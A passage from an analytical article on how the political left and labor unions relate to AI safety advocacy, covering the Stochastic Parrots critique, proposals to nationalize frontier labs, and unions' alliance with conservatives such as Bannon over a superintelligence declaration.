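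The post traces the left's silence to the Stochastic Parrots critics, whose doubts about language models led many on the left to dismiss any warning about powerful models as advertising. The writer thinks those doubts have proved wrong but that the critics' concerns about the environment and bias remain sound.

The left has campaigned against data centers and against bad uses of AI, such as chatbot therapists. The post argues that the left should also regulate what models are able to do, since New York's RAISE Act and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act don't require companies to monitor unreleased models they use internally. The writer would nationalize the labs, either by placing officials inside them who can stop dangerous work or by limiting frontier development to a public laboratory. A public lab's charter could guarantee data workers a living wage and pay creators for their work, so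 unions would gain something from the safety agenda.

The post's weakest claim is that only the left is willing to interfere with the industry's profits. Bannon and Beck have signed a text that would send some AI executives to prison. The post also says that dangerous AI behavior probably comes from market competition, but concedes in the introduction that a democratically controlled system could still go wrong for technical reasons. Organizers who accepted only the first explanation might think public ownership had solved the problem.

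### Hype and the right

Unions have a practical reason to worry about hype. At the declaration's launch, Tegmark said that superintelligence "by definition, can replace every human job", according to Dawn. Employers would welcome workers believing this, because people who expect a machine to replace them soon tend to settle for less. Safety advocates need the public to take future systems seriously, while unions in bargaining need to insist that today's systems can't do their members' work. These positions are compatible, because the systems that safety advocates are warning about haven't been built. The Tech Institute tries to keep the two claims separate by stressing the technology's limits in its statement.

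The claim that the declaration serves the industry is harder to defend. Dawn reports that major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House have fiercely criticized the Future of Life Institute for "doomerism" that they say would slow innovation and help China. Companies looking for free advertising would have little reason to attack the institute.

Working with the right has different drawbacks. Bannon champions mass deportation, which the AFL-CIO resolved to oppose at its June convention. A joint platform could make him more respectable to union members. It also leaves out whatever one side can't accept, which may be why the declaration doesn't mention bargaining or the climate. The right could also end up leading the cause. In *The Critics are Right*, Catherine Bracy, a progressive, writes that the left's case on AI is mostly about economic structures and "lacks soul", and that the most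 compelling argument for regulation she had heard came from Bannon.

Weingarten defends the alliance by arguing that AFT alone can put only so much pressure on lawmakers, who would be more nervous if several unions, churches and some conservatives made the same demand. The alliance doesn't seem to have silenced its member unions on other subjects so far. AFT has been boycotting the retailer Target partly over immigration enforcement, and the AFL-CIO convention endorsed the boycott three months after the declaration came out.
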